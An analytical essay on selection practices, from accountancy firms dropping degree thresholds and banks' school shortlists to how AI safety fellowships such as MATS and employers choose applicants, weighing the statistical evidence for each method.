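In August 2015 EY, one of the world's four largest accountancy firms, stopped requiring British applicants to have an upper-second-class degree (a "2:1") and the equivalent of three B grades at A-level, the exams taken at the end of school. It would instead give them numerical tests and online assessments of their "strengths". Accountancy Age's *EY overhauls post-education recruitment selection process* (2015) reported that the talent management firm Capp had reviewed EY's student selection for 18 months and concluded that its strengths-based approach reliably indicated success in the job. EY also studied more than 400 of its own graduates and found no evidence that success at university correlated with success in later professional qualifications, though certain strengths did, according to Times Higher Education's *Ernst and Young drops degree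 classification threshold for graduate recruitment* (2015).

EY's finding is about accountancy qualifications, not job performance. It also suffers from range restriction, because EY had already screened these graduates on their grades. If that screening reduced a true correlation of 0.2 to about 0.1, a study of 400 people would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

PwC, a rival firm, made a more modest claim in Recruiter's *Firms focus on cultural fit* (2015), that its online behavioral test predicted success in professional exams just as well as its academic requirements did. That is a better reason to drop a requirement, because the test can take the requirement's place. Grant Thornton had a weaker reason. Its staff had met students on campus who they instinctively felt would fit in, then discovered that the students' grades were too low. A firm that drops a grade requirement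 for that reason is replacing a measure that has some predictive validity with a gut feeling.

EY reported in early 2017 that applications to its student programs had risen by 75% and that it had received 37,000 for about 1,600 places. Of the graduates and school leavers who joined in 2016, 18% would have been ineligible under the old rules (Scottish Financial News, *Removal of academic entry criteria is driving social mobility, says EY*). The share of recruits from state schools rose by 10 percentage points, to 49% of graduates and 59% of school leavers (Rodionova, 2017, *EY's 'blind CV' policy for all trainee applications has inspired surge*).

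So EY changed its hires as well as its applicant pool. The 18% is the most convincing of these figures because it counts people whom the old rules would have excluded. The rise in state-school recruits is harder to interpret because EY had also removed work experience and positions of responsibility from the application form and hidden applicants' CVs from assessors, and any of these changes could have contributed.

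EY's announcement gave no exam results or performance ratings for the new recruits, although the firm was unusually well placed to collect them. Perhaps two hundred or more people whom it would previously have turned away were working beside colleagues who had met the old standard and sitting the same exams. Comparing the two groups would have provided better evidence than the original study of 400, which included few or no people below the cut-off.

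PwC dropped its 2:1 requirement in 2022, which it said would make more than 70,000 additional students a year eligible to apply. The share of British employers with no minimum entry requirement has risen from 11% to 23%, according to Prospects Luminate, but has barely moved since 2022–23.

Removing a grade requirement doesn't remove every obstacle for poorer applicants. A University College London study of British employers, summarized in ISE's *7 evidence-based actions to hire untapped talent*, found that graduates from lower socio-economic backgrounds were 32% less likely to get an offer than those from professional families. Half of the gap arose during the online sift and tests, and half in face-to-face assessments. Among applicants who had studied the same subject at the same university, working-class graduates were still 18% less likely to get one. The tests may have measured real differences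 in skill, which the study couldn't rule out without data on job performance. But an employer that replaces grades with online tests can't assume the tests will treat all backgrounds alike.

These reforms also mainly concerned grades, not the university's name. But in 2015 Deloitte hid candidates' schools and universities from interviewers, according to ICAEW's *Will more open recruitment styles benefit accountancy*. Interviewers who don't know a candidate's university can't reward it, but they can still hear an accent or ask about hobbies.

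### Grades read against the applicant's school

Deloitte also adopted contextual recruitment, in which an employer considers applicants' achievements in light of their circumstances. The recruitment company Rare introduced the main British system in 2015. The Law Gazette reported that Rare built one database of exam results at more than 4,000 schools and colleges and another of 2.5 million postcodes. The system combined this data with applicants' answers to questions about their background.

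The system uses "flags" to mark circumstances such as past eligibility for free school meals or time spent in care. It also produces a Performance Index, which the Sutton Trust describes as a measure of academic outperformance, by comparing an applicant's final school grades with the average at the same school that year. Suppose two applicants each have an A and two Bs, but the average student got three As at the first applicant's school and three Cs at the second's. The two would be equal under a grade cut-off, but the second would score much higher on the index.

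Employers decide how to use this information. The Bar Council's *Fair Recruitment Guide* (2017) suggests, for example, interviewing every borderline applicant who has a flag and an index above 30%. A rule like this changes only the decisions about which the employer was already unsure.

*How to use contextual recruitment to boost social mobility* (Kellman, 2026) reports results from the first ten years of Rare's system. The proportion of applications from state schools outside the top-performing tenth had risen by 76%, and disadvantaged applicants whom the system identified in 2024–25 got offers at about the average rate. Kellman works for Rare, which sells the system, and gives no offer rate for similar applicants before employers adopted it or at employers that don't use it. Kellman advises employers to look at the contextual data again after interviews when choosing between borderline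 candidates. If they do, the similar offer rates are partly a result of the system, so they aren't independent evidence that these applicants interviewed equally well.

The best evidence that such applicants do well in the job is indirect. The Bridge Group's *Socio-economic Background and Early Career Progression in the Law* (2018) found that state-school trainees at leading law firms were more likely than others to get the highest performance ratings. So were trainees who were the first in their family to attend university, 14% of whom got those ratings, compared with 10% of the rest. This suggests that the firms could have lowered the bar slightly for state-school applicants without hiring weaker lawyers. But the study didn't separate out the trainees who got in because of contextual data, who are the ones an employer considering the system would want to know about.

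Kellman cites a recent British survey in which only a third of employers used contextual tools. Making The Leap's *Social Mobility in Graduate Jobs* reports that British employers have tended to put outreach ahead of removing barriers in their own selection. Outreach brings in more applicants, but employers that don't change their selection process may reject many of the people they encouraged to apply.

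### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

In June 2016 Goldman Sachs announced that it would stop holding first-round undergraduate interviews on elite campuses. Students anywhere could apply, and those it selected would record their interview answers on video. Goldman was then recruiting from about 400 schools, but more than half of its undergraduate hires came from fewer than 50 of them, according to Human Resources Online's *Goldman Sachs ditches on-campus interviews for Ivy League schools*. Russell Horwitz, an executive in its securities division, said the bank had found that students from places like Harvard and Yale might be less likely to stay. He also pointed out that Goldman's chief financial officer had gone to Rutgers.

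Goldman Sachs (2020) reported that it interviewed students from 643 schools in 2015 and from 1,250 for its latest class. Staff, not an algorithm, reviewed the videos. Goldman didn't report how many of the additional schools produced a hire, whether its old target schools still supplied more than half of the class, or whether the new recruits stayed longer, which had been one of its reasons for the change.

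Goldman also introduced standard questions to compare candidates more easily. Given the evidence for structured interviews, this may have improved its hiring more than the longer list of schools did. But because the bank made both changes at once, their effects would be hard to separate even with good data on its later recruits.

McKinsey's expansion was more ambitious. Its chief people officer, Katy George, said in Burton and Confino's *Why McKinsey is pivoting from pedigree to potential* (2023) that the firm had gone from about 700 schools to about 1,500 and wanted to reach 5,000. The firm's other figures don't quite match. McKinsey's *A year of impact* (2023) puts the total at about 1,400 at the end of 2023, and its *Exceptional can come from anywhere* gives a starting point of 500 "academic sources" and a total of more than 1,700. The counts probably depend on what the firm regards as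 a source. They also don't show how much hiring changed, since a firm that hired 990 people from its usual schools and one from each of ten others could truthfully report ten new sources.

McKinsey changed how it assessed candidates. George said that students on campuses full of would-be consultants had an advantage in case interviews because they practiced together. The firm therefore introduced Solve, a video game that tests problem-solving without business terms, and put practice questions and coaching tips online. More than 150,000 candidates had played Solve in two years, but George had no figure for how many were hired. McKinsey's accounts also don't report job performance by type of school.

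### The return to short lists

By 2025 some American employers were narrowing their lists. According to Angelo, the Veris Insights survey found that more companies than in 2022 were recruiting only from a shortlist of schools, and that most of the others also concentrated on target schools but accepted applications from elsewhere. GE Appliances cut its campus visits from 45 or 50 schools a year to 15. McKinsey planned in-person events at about 20 universities and removed "We hire people, not degrees" from its careers page.

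If Veris surveyed about 150 companies in both years, sampling error alone means that the true change behind its reported rise from 17% to 26% could be anything from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points. In a Forbes survey cited by Korn Ferry (2025), a recruitment company, a third of employers said they were less likely to hire Ivy League graduates than five years earlier, which suggests a different trend. Both findings could be true if employers disagree about elite universities, or if some now have short lists of state schools near their offices.

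Recruiters who have gone back to short lists mention the cost of sending staff around the country. That is a good reason to visit fewer campuses, but it doesn't explain why a firm would choose Harvard over a state university or ignore people who apply online. Korn Ferry gives the expense of campus recruiting as one reason firms have moved away from the Ivy League, and Goldman introduced recorded interviews partly to avoid depending on the campuses its staff could reach.

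AI-written résumés are a better explanation for the renewed interest in a university's name. If a chatbot has polished every application, recruiters learn less from the descriptions of jobs and achievements, and facts that a chatbot can't improve become more useful by comparison. The timing also fits, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. But a chatbot can't improve grades, previous employers or supervised test results either, and most of these reflect more directly what the applicant can do.

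The volume of applications adds to the problem. More than a million people apply to McKinsey each year, according to its *Built for everyone, not just those who accept the offer*. Spending one minute on each application would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine people working full-time for a year. A firm with 40,000 employees could easily afford that, but one minute with a polished résumé reveals very little, and properly assessing a million people would be enormously expensive.

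The share of companies surveyed by Veris that treated diversity as a priority when choosing schools fell from nearly 60% in 2022 to 31% in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List* (2026). Unlike the change in shortlists, this drop is far too large to be sampling error. It suggests that many firms had added campuses to reach particular groups of students, and had less reason to keep visiting once diversity became less of a priority.

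Weaker hiring probably matters as well. George explained McKinsey's expansion partly by the tight labor market and the firm's need to hire at every level, so it makes sense that firms would look less widely when they need fewer people. American law firms, for instance, took an average of eight second-year students per office for the summer of 2025, down from ten in 2022 and 2023, according to NALP (2026). But the labor market can't be the whole explanation, because Angelo also reports that the new approach resembles that of 2018 and 2019, when the labor market was tight and firms still preferred to meet students in person.

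None of the recruiters in these reports said that people from the added schools had done badly, so the reversal isn't evidence that widening the lists lowered the quality of hires. Nor is it evidence of success, since a firm that had found excellent people at its new schools would have had a strong reason to keep recruiting there.

### Why a fixed list hides its own mistakes

In a 2025 survey by NACE, the American association of colleges and employers, employers' top strategy for choosing schools was to return to those where they had established relationships and had recruited successfully. AACSB's *The Future of Business School Recruitment* (2026) includes a similar prediction that employers will keep recruiting at a school if its graduates "deliver in the workplace." But a school that a firm has never tried can't build up a record with that firm, however good its graduates are.

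Economists and computer scientists call this the exploration-exploitation problem. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best now, and exploring means trying a less familiar one to learn whether it is better.

Suppose a firm holds 100 interviews a year, and 10% of its interviews at listed schools lead to a hire. It thinks there is a three-in-four chance that only 4% of interviews at unlisted schools would lead to a hire, and a one-in-four chance that 20% would. The average is 8%, so a firm that considers only the current year's hires will stay with its list every year and make 50 hires in five years.

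Now suppose the firm spends the first year interviewing at unlisted schools. It can expect eight hires that year instead of ten, but 100 interviews are enough to tell a rate of 4% from one of 20%. If the rate is 4%, the firm returns to its list and makes ten hires a year. If the rate is 20%, the firm keeps recruiting at the unlisted schools and makes 20 a year. On average, it will make 12.5 hires in each of the next four years, for a five-year total of 58. The firm can expect to give up two hires in the first year and gain ten over the next four, even though it was right to think that the unlisted schools were probably worse.

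A firm gains more from widening its list when it knows less about the unlisted schools and will keep hiring for longer. A firm that already knows those schools well has nothing to learn, and one that will hire for only one year can't use what it learns in later hiring.

### An algorithm that favors unfamiliar applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire. An algorithm that chose better interviewees could therefore save a lot of staff time.

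The researchers built two algorithms and trained both on applicants from 2016 and 2017. The standard one estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, based on what had happened to similar people, and picked those with the highest chances. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity is high when an applicant's education, work history or other traits are rare among the people in the algorithm's interview data. If a familiar type of applicant has an estimated 12% chance and a 2-point bonus, and an unusual applicant has a 9% chance and an 8-point bonus, the unusual applicant gets the interview. The result is then added to the data, and the bonus for similar people shrinks. With a single rare trait, data on four times as many people who have it would roughly halve the bonus.

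Li and colleagues then had each algorithm choose from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, updating it after every 100 applicants. The table compares the algorithms' choices with the recruiters'.

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Female interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
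| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred how those applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses in the applicants they turned down that the data didn't capture, so the researchers made two further checks.

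The first test covered only applicants the company had interviewed. Those whom the algorithms ranked highly were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to the outcome. The second test relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting hidden weaknesses. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those whom the algorithms scored highly were also more likely to be hired.

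The study is strong evidence that this company could have chosen its interviewees better. It is weaker evidence that exploration improves hiring, because the standard algorithm, which didn't explore, had a slightly higher hiring rate. The exploration bonus mainly changed who got the interviews. In theory exploration improves hiring later, once the algorithm has learned from its experiments, but the test lasted only 16 months. The algorithm's learning was also limited to applicants the company had actually interviewed. If it chose 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five.

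Some of the effect on diversity came from giving the algorithm data on applicants' race and gender, which could raise legal problems for an employer. When Li and colleagues withheld this data, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring algorithm's choices fell from 24% to 14%. That was still higher than the recruiters' share, and the people the algorithm chose were still much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

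The study didn't test a list of target schools. The data showed whether an applicant had attended a top-50 institution, but not which one, so the algorithm couldn't give a bonus to a particular university that the company had never tried. An employer could apply the same principle without an algorithm by reserving some interviews for applicants from unfamiliar universities and recording how they did.

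The study measured quality by whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. Interviewers graded candidates on cultural fit as well as technical skill, so an algorithm trained on their decisions could learn to find people they would enjoy working with. Li and colleagues had job ratings for only 296 people in the training data. Among them, the people recruiters would have favored did no better in the job, but those with higher scores from the exploring algorithm tended to have better ratings. The sample was small and included only people who had already been hired, so this is only a hint that the algorithm was finding better workers.

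## How AI safety organizations find and select people

AI safety organizations also have a school list, but they use it to start student clubs, not to fill jobs. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, name 36 American universities and colleges where they want students to found AI safety groups. A list like this affects outreach, and so who hears about the field. Fellowships then choose whom to train, and employers choose whom to hire. An organization can favor famous campuses at one of these stages and ignore the university's name at the others.

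### Which campuses get student groups

Much of the money for these groups used to come from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. In July 2025 it handed the job to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and supports people entering the field. Through its Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos gives a new group $500 to start with and more money later against a budget, and it pairs the organizers with experienced mentors. Students apply with a form that takes about an hour and ends with two recorded answers. Kairos makes most decisions without a call, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*

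Kairos's announcement of the program names no preferred universities. In fall 2025 Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. The past participants quoted by Pathfinder studied at Oxford, Cornell and Chicago, but also at the University of Turin and at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil. A list of successful applicants doesn't show whether Kairos would treat equally good organizers from famous and obscure universities the same way.

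The list of 36 comes from a newer project, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds. The list includes Duke and Pennsylvania, large state universities such as Texas A&M and Penn State, two historically Black colleges (Howard and Spelman), and small liberal arts colleges such as Williams and Pomona. It has no community colleges or regional state colleges. Chin and Rodskog count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With 36 schools on the list, at least 27 of the 63 top universities without a group aren't priorities either. Chin and Rodskog also accept leads from schools that aren't on the list, including foreign ones.

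Chin and Rodskog work through campuses because of a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. They also point to the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, which began by reading papers together and became major sources of staff. Some students went from vague interest to a full-time job within a year. This is decent evidence that existing groups work, but it can't show which campus should get the next one. Chin and Rodskog don't explain how they picked the 36 schools, beyond calling them top schools that could sustain a group. They started with the United States because they have few staff, know American universities and think the country matters a lot.

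They also criticize how groups have started so far. A student had to learn about AI safety at a university with no group, find out that funding existed, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. If they are right, a fund open to every university will still mostly reach campuses where students already know someone in the field.

The older program also had a wide reach. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended about $5.9 million for university organizers between 2022 and 2024, at universities including Ateneo de Manila, Boğaziçi in Istanbul, Cambridge and Brown. Claremont McKenna and William & Mary were also included, but both are on the 2026 list of schools without an AI safety group. Their groups may have closed, or may have focused on something other than AI safety, since the program also funded groups on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most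 good.

One earlier program did explicitly select students by university. Open Philanthropy offered scholarships to altruistic students from abroad who were about to start a degree at a top university in the United States or Britain. A student with the same grades and motives who was going to a less famous university couldn't apply.

### Fellowships near a campus, and fellowships online

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) planned a ten-week research fellowship in Harvard Square for up to 15 people in spring 2026. CBAI advertised that its office is five minutes from Harvard Yard and that fellows share workspace and events with the Harvard and MIT student groups. The two groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester, and the MIT group, MAIA, runs machine learning bootcamps with CBAI.

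Applicants fill in a general form, and some mentors also ask them to answer a question, do a test task or take a coding screen. They then have a 15-minute interview with CBAI and another with the mentor. None of these steps depends on where the applicant studied, and CBAI pays for housing, so someone from Texas can take part. But CBAI reviews applications as they arrive and offers a $100 gift card for referring a fellow. Students who share a workspace with the fellows will probably hear about the program sooner and find someone to refer them more easily.

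Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time program that matches people with research mentors. The program is remote, so applicants don't need to live near Harvard or Berkeley. It is open to everyone from undergraduates to professionals, and many successful applicants had no research experience. However, SPAR says that mentors judge applicants by their own criteria, so two mentors can disagree about the same application for the same reasons that Rivera's résumé readers did.

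### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, with mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. It can compare applicants' test scores with the ratings their mentors later gave them, the kind of data that consultancies keep private. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis, covers five cohorts. Some of its written conclusions contradict its own tables, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

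For the summer 2026 program, selection went as follows:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. In the empirical track, which covers experimental research, roughly the top 600 advanced.
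3. Applicants chose particular mentors to apply to. The mentors reviewed the applications, sometimes added interviews or work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list.

About 5% of applicants therefore got an offer. The score in the second step was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, and software engineering and mathematics made up the rest. MATS also multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the research on offer, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with 80 for research skills, 60 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills would score 71.5 overall with directly relevant experience and 55.5 with distant experience.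 That 16-point gap is much larger than most changes in soft skills could produce.

This formula doesn't include the applicant's university. In its advice to applicants, MATS asks for commitment to the mission, a record of research or relevant skill, and credible references, and doesn't mention schools. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* adds that all backgrounds are welcome and that applicants don't need experience in AI safety. But a university's name could have affected the scores, because a language model produced them and audits have found that some models slightly favor MIT. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* describes the review as "partially-blinded" but doesn't specify what MATS hid from reviewers.

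MATS also hasn't broken down these results by university. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' highest degrees (in the latest cohort, 35% had a bachelor's and 32% a master's) but not where they earned them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether applicants from famous universities did better than others with the same score.

The MATS application tested applicants' views as well as their skills. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants were asked to rank AI risks, and that MATS scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. This is a test of fit, but with the purpose of the work rather than with anyone's hobbies. It may also favor applicants who have read AI safety blogs.

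MATS has since changed its process a little. For the program that starts in January 2027, it gave everyone a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track could also have to take a test of research taste and a coding assessment lasting three to five hours.

### Whether the tests predicted fellows' performance

Applicants to three earlier MATS cohorts took a standard coding test from CodeSignal. The table, based on MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, shows how well their scores predicted admission and mentors' later ratings. The first measure is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 means the test predicted no better than chance.

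| Cohort | Coding score and admission | Correlation of coding score with mentors' ratings | Number of fellows with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on MATS's coding test were more likely to get in, but once in they did no better than the others. Averaged across the three cohorts, the correlation between coding scores and ratings is about −0.09, and the data are compatible with values from about −0.23 to +0.05. MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight.

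That may be the right decision, but the table supports it less than it appears to. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so range restriction applies. Like hires from unlisted schools, fellows with poor coding scores probably had to be impressive in another way to get in, such as having published good research. This could even make a useful test correlate negatively with the ratings. MATS could check by admitting a few people without regard to their coding scores.

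The other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. Everything MATS knew about fellows when they applied accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the same three cohorts. These figures are too high, because with about sixty fellows each additional measure explains nearly 2% of the variation by chance. Mentors scored fellows on research execution, domain skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but those who scored well on one usually scored well on all four, which suggests that mentors mostly recorded an overall impression rather than judging each quality separately.

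The only outcome available for summer 2026 was whether mentors wanted an applicant. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the main score predicted this fairly well across all empirical applicants (0.82 on the measure in the table's second column), but less well among those who reached the last stage (0.68). The score barely correlated with results on a take-home task that Anthropic designed, though only 87 people took the task and MATS had already screened them heavily.

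MATS also advanced some applicants by other routes, a small-scale form of the exploration that a fixed school list prevents. Mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants who advanced because of their coding scores, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. So the coding test identified people whom mentors wanted and the main score had missed, although nobody yet knew how well they would do.

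Another 14 had failed the second stage but were training with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs a separate selection process. Eight of them were good enough for a mentor to rank, mostly through that process. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a research problem of their choice, and wants "the most promising people, not just those with the best credentials". This is a full work sample, open to anyone who can spare the time. The eight aren't independent proof that the process works, since Nanda presumably already thought well of them when taking them on as trainees.

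### Referees inside the field

Applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program could name two referees. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of this gap arises because many people who failed the first screen never supplied referees. Among empirical applicants in the last stage, having such a referee only weakly predicted whether mentors ranked them.

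In the previous cohort, fellows with a referee in the field later got slightly better ratings, averaging 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31 for the rest. But the referee's employer didn't help predict ratings once MATS accounted for its own reviewers' scores, though this comparison used only 59 fellows (MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*). MATS's analysis still recommends showing these referees more prominently to mentors. That could recreate some of the advantage of a target school, because students at MIT can meet AI safety researchers at a weekend retreat, an opportunity that students at colleges without an AI safety group usually lack.

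### Hiring at Open Philanthropy in 2018

Fellowships choose people for a few months, so an employer may want more evidence than a fellowship does. The fullest account of a hiring round is Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, which describes how Open Philanthropy hired general research analysts. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid work tests done at home, an interview, and a three-month paid trial in the office. Graders marked the work tests without knowing whose they were. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve people who took part in the trial. It also hired one applicant without a trial because their work tests were so good.

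Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, although the organizers had feared that such a demanding process would put people off. Choosing among the applicants was harder, because more than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organization's aims. In most cases, the organizers couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Tests borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over years, were fair and reliable but less relevant to the work than a new test that simulated evaluating a grant. However, the new test may have favored people who already knew certain ideas.

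Open Philanthropy advertised the job widely, including on a podcast and through emails to university departments. Yet 90% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests had heard about it from several sources in the organization's existing networks, and none had come from outreach to strangers. Muehlhauser thought that about a quarter of the 58 might not have applied without personal encouragement.

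Muehlhauser doesn't give the same figure for all applicants, so we can't tell from this whether the best people were already in the network. If 90% of all applicants had also come through the network, network applicants were no better than the others, and if only 50% had, they were much better. Blind grading can't answer this question either, because it protects only applicants who hear about the job and pass the résumé screen. Muehlhauser counted the lack of diversity among applicants as a failure of outreach.

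### Disagreement about what to select for

Some people in the field think MATS increasingly selects for skill in machine learning at the expense of understanding why AI might be dangerous. They worry that it has become a route into well-paid industry jobs for people who don't much care about the risk. MATS's defenders reply that most of its mentors want fellows with machine learning skill, and that fellows can learn strategy on the job.

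MATS's data don't settle the argument. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, but a stable rating could hide the change the critics complain about if mentors now value different things. Better coders tended to get lower marks from their mentors for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. This could support the critics, but it could also be because MATS admitted some weaker coders for their unusual commitment.

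An older criticism is that organizers trust interviews too much. Yale EA, the effective altruism group at Yale, scored applicants to its introductory fellowship and found that the scores didn't predict how involved people later became. Commenters objected that the group had studied only people it admitted. That objection is fair for fall 2018, when the group interviewed 37 people for about 15 places, but less convincing for the spring fellowships, which admitted most applicants. In a later fall, the group admitted everyone it interviewed, so it could see how the people it would normally have rejected did.

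## Which of the employers' reasons hold for AI safety organizations

An AI safety organization that copied a consultancy's school list would need the consultancy's reasons to hold in its own case. The argument would run like this:

1. Strong candidates make up a larger share of students at famous universities.
2. A university's name adds information even when an employer has seen the rest of the application.
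3. Assessing everyone who applies costs too much.
4. Staff from famous universities help an organization win the trust of governments, AI companies and funders.
5. People with similar backgrounds work better together.

The density of strong candidates at a school matters only because assessing applicants costs money. An employer that could assess everyone for free would have no reason to start with particular schools. But credibility could justify a list of target schools even if graduates of lesser-known universities did equally good work.

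### Whether strong candidates are denser at famous universities

Students at target schools almost certainly have higher general academic ability on average, because these universities admit people with high test scores. They have also had more chances to learn about AI safety. *AI safety university groups*, an early case for campus outreach, reports that the vast majority of students had not heard of AI safety, even among those interested in AI. Harvard, MIT and Berkeley have groups that tell their students about it.

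The field created part of this advantage itself. If it had started its first groups at Purdue and Georgia Tech, more of the well-prepared applicants would now come from those universities.

An employer also needs people who would take the job. Suppose able students are five times as common at a famous university as elsewhere, but banks and consultancies recruit there so heavily that these students are half as likely to consider a nonprofit. Able students who would consider one are then only two and a half times as common there.

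An admissions decision is also often older evidence for AI safety programs than for banks. Banks hire mostly final-year students, whom an admissions office judged about four years earlier. AI safety programs choose from a much wider range of people. In the 2025 call for applicants *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Neel Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 people from four recent cohorts. Only seven were undergraduates. Others included nine doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. For a thirty-year-old software engineer, the admissions decision is about thirteen years old.

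So density is a decent reason for programs aimed at undergraduates to favor some campuses, but a poor one for employers hiring mid-career people.

### Whether the name adds anything to the rest of the application

Banks and consultancies hire novices in large groups and train them, so they have little past work to judge applicants by. A small research organization usually can't hire this way. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says the field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers. An organization with nobody to train novices has to hire people who can already do some of the work, and those people usually have something to show for it, such as a paper, a piece of software or a policy memo.

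Past work seems to predict later work. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model based on application data had a 72% to 78% chance of ranking a fellow who later published above one who didn't. In the two most recent cohorts, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records contributed most to the model's predictions. These figures are probably too high, because MATS built and tested the model on the same fellows, 21 to 87 per cohort. Papers are also easier to write at a university with a good laboratory, so an employer that counts papers still gives some weight to the university.

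A second measure helps most when it is accurate and doesn't overlap with the first. If two measures have validities r₁ and r₂ and correlate with each other at r₁₂, their combined validity R is given by:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose a work test has a validity of 0.40, a university's selectivity has a validity of 0.19, and the two correlate at 0.3. Using both raises the validity only from 0.40 to about 0.41. Even if the two were uncorrelated, it would rise to 0.44.

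MATS seems to have found a better second measure in its test of research taste, which is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, scores on this test predicted whether mentors wanted an applicant about as well as the main application score did, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Nobody knows yet whether the test predicts how fellows perform.

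The case for considering an applicant's university is strongest when the applicant is twenty, has published nothing and has taken no test. An employer can often get the missing evidence by setting a test. Open online courses can also provide evidence of ability if somebody marks the students' work, but finishing an unmarked course is better evidence of interest than of ability. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven, according to 80,000 Hours.

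### Whether assessing everyone costs too much

Reading every application is hard for a small organization. If 800 people apply for a job and a researcher spends ten minutes on each application, that takes 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. A bank can assign a campus team to do this, but in an organization of eight people, the researchers have to do it themselves.

The organization therefore needs a filter, but it doesn't have to be the university. A cheap test can do the same job if it is accurate enough and takes almost no staff time. Remote testing also avoids the cost of sending staff to campuses, which is one of the banks' reasons for choosing particular ones.

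An organization can spread the work of selection over several stages, as Nanda does. After the research task of 12 to 20 hours, about 32 applicants go on to a paid five-week online phase, and about eight reach the in-person program, chosen mainly on a two-week research sprint. Much of the work falls on the applicants. If 300 people (an invented number) each spent 15 hours on the task, they would spend 4,500 hours, and nearly nine in ten would get no further. Nanda tries to make the task useful in itself, and says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to pursue research. But a student with an evening job may not have 15 hours to spare. Paying applicants for long tests, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018, would help.

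A tiny organization may not hire often enough to justify building a good test. It can instead rely on fellowships, where mentors have watched people do research for months. This is much better evidence than a university's name. MATS, one such fellowship, says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

If most employers hire from the same few fellowships, those fellowships become the new target schools. An employer that considers only MATS fellows will miss any good candidates among the roughly 95% of MATS applicants who got no offer.

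Some AI safety jobs attract too few qualified applicants. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. A school list could save time in choosing fellows, but it would make the staff job harder to fill.

### Whether prestige wins credibility

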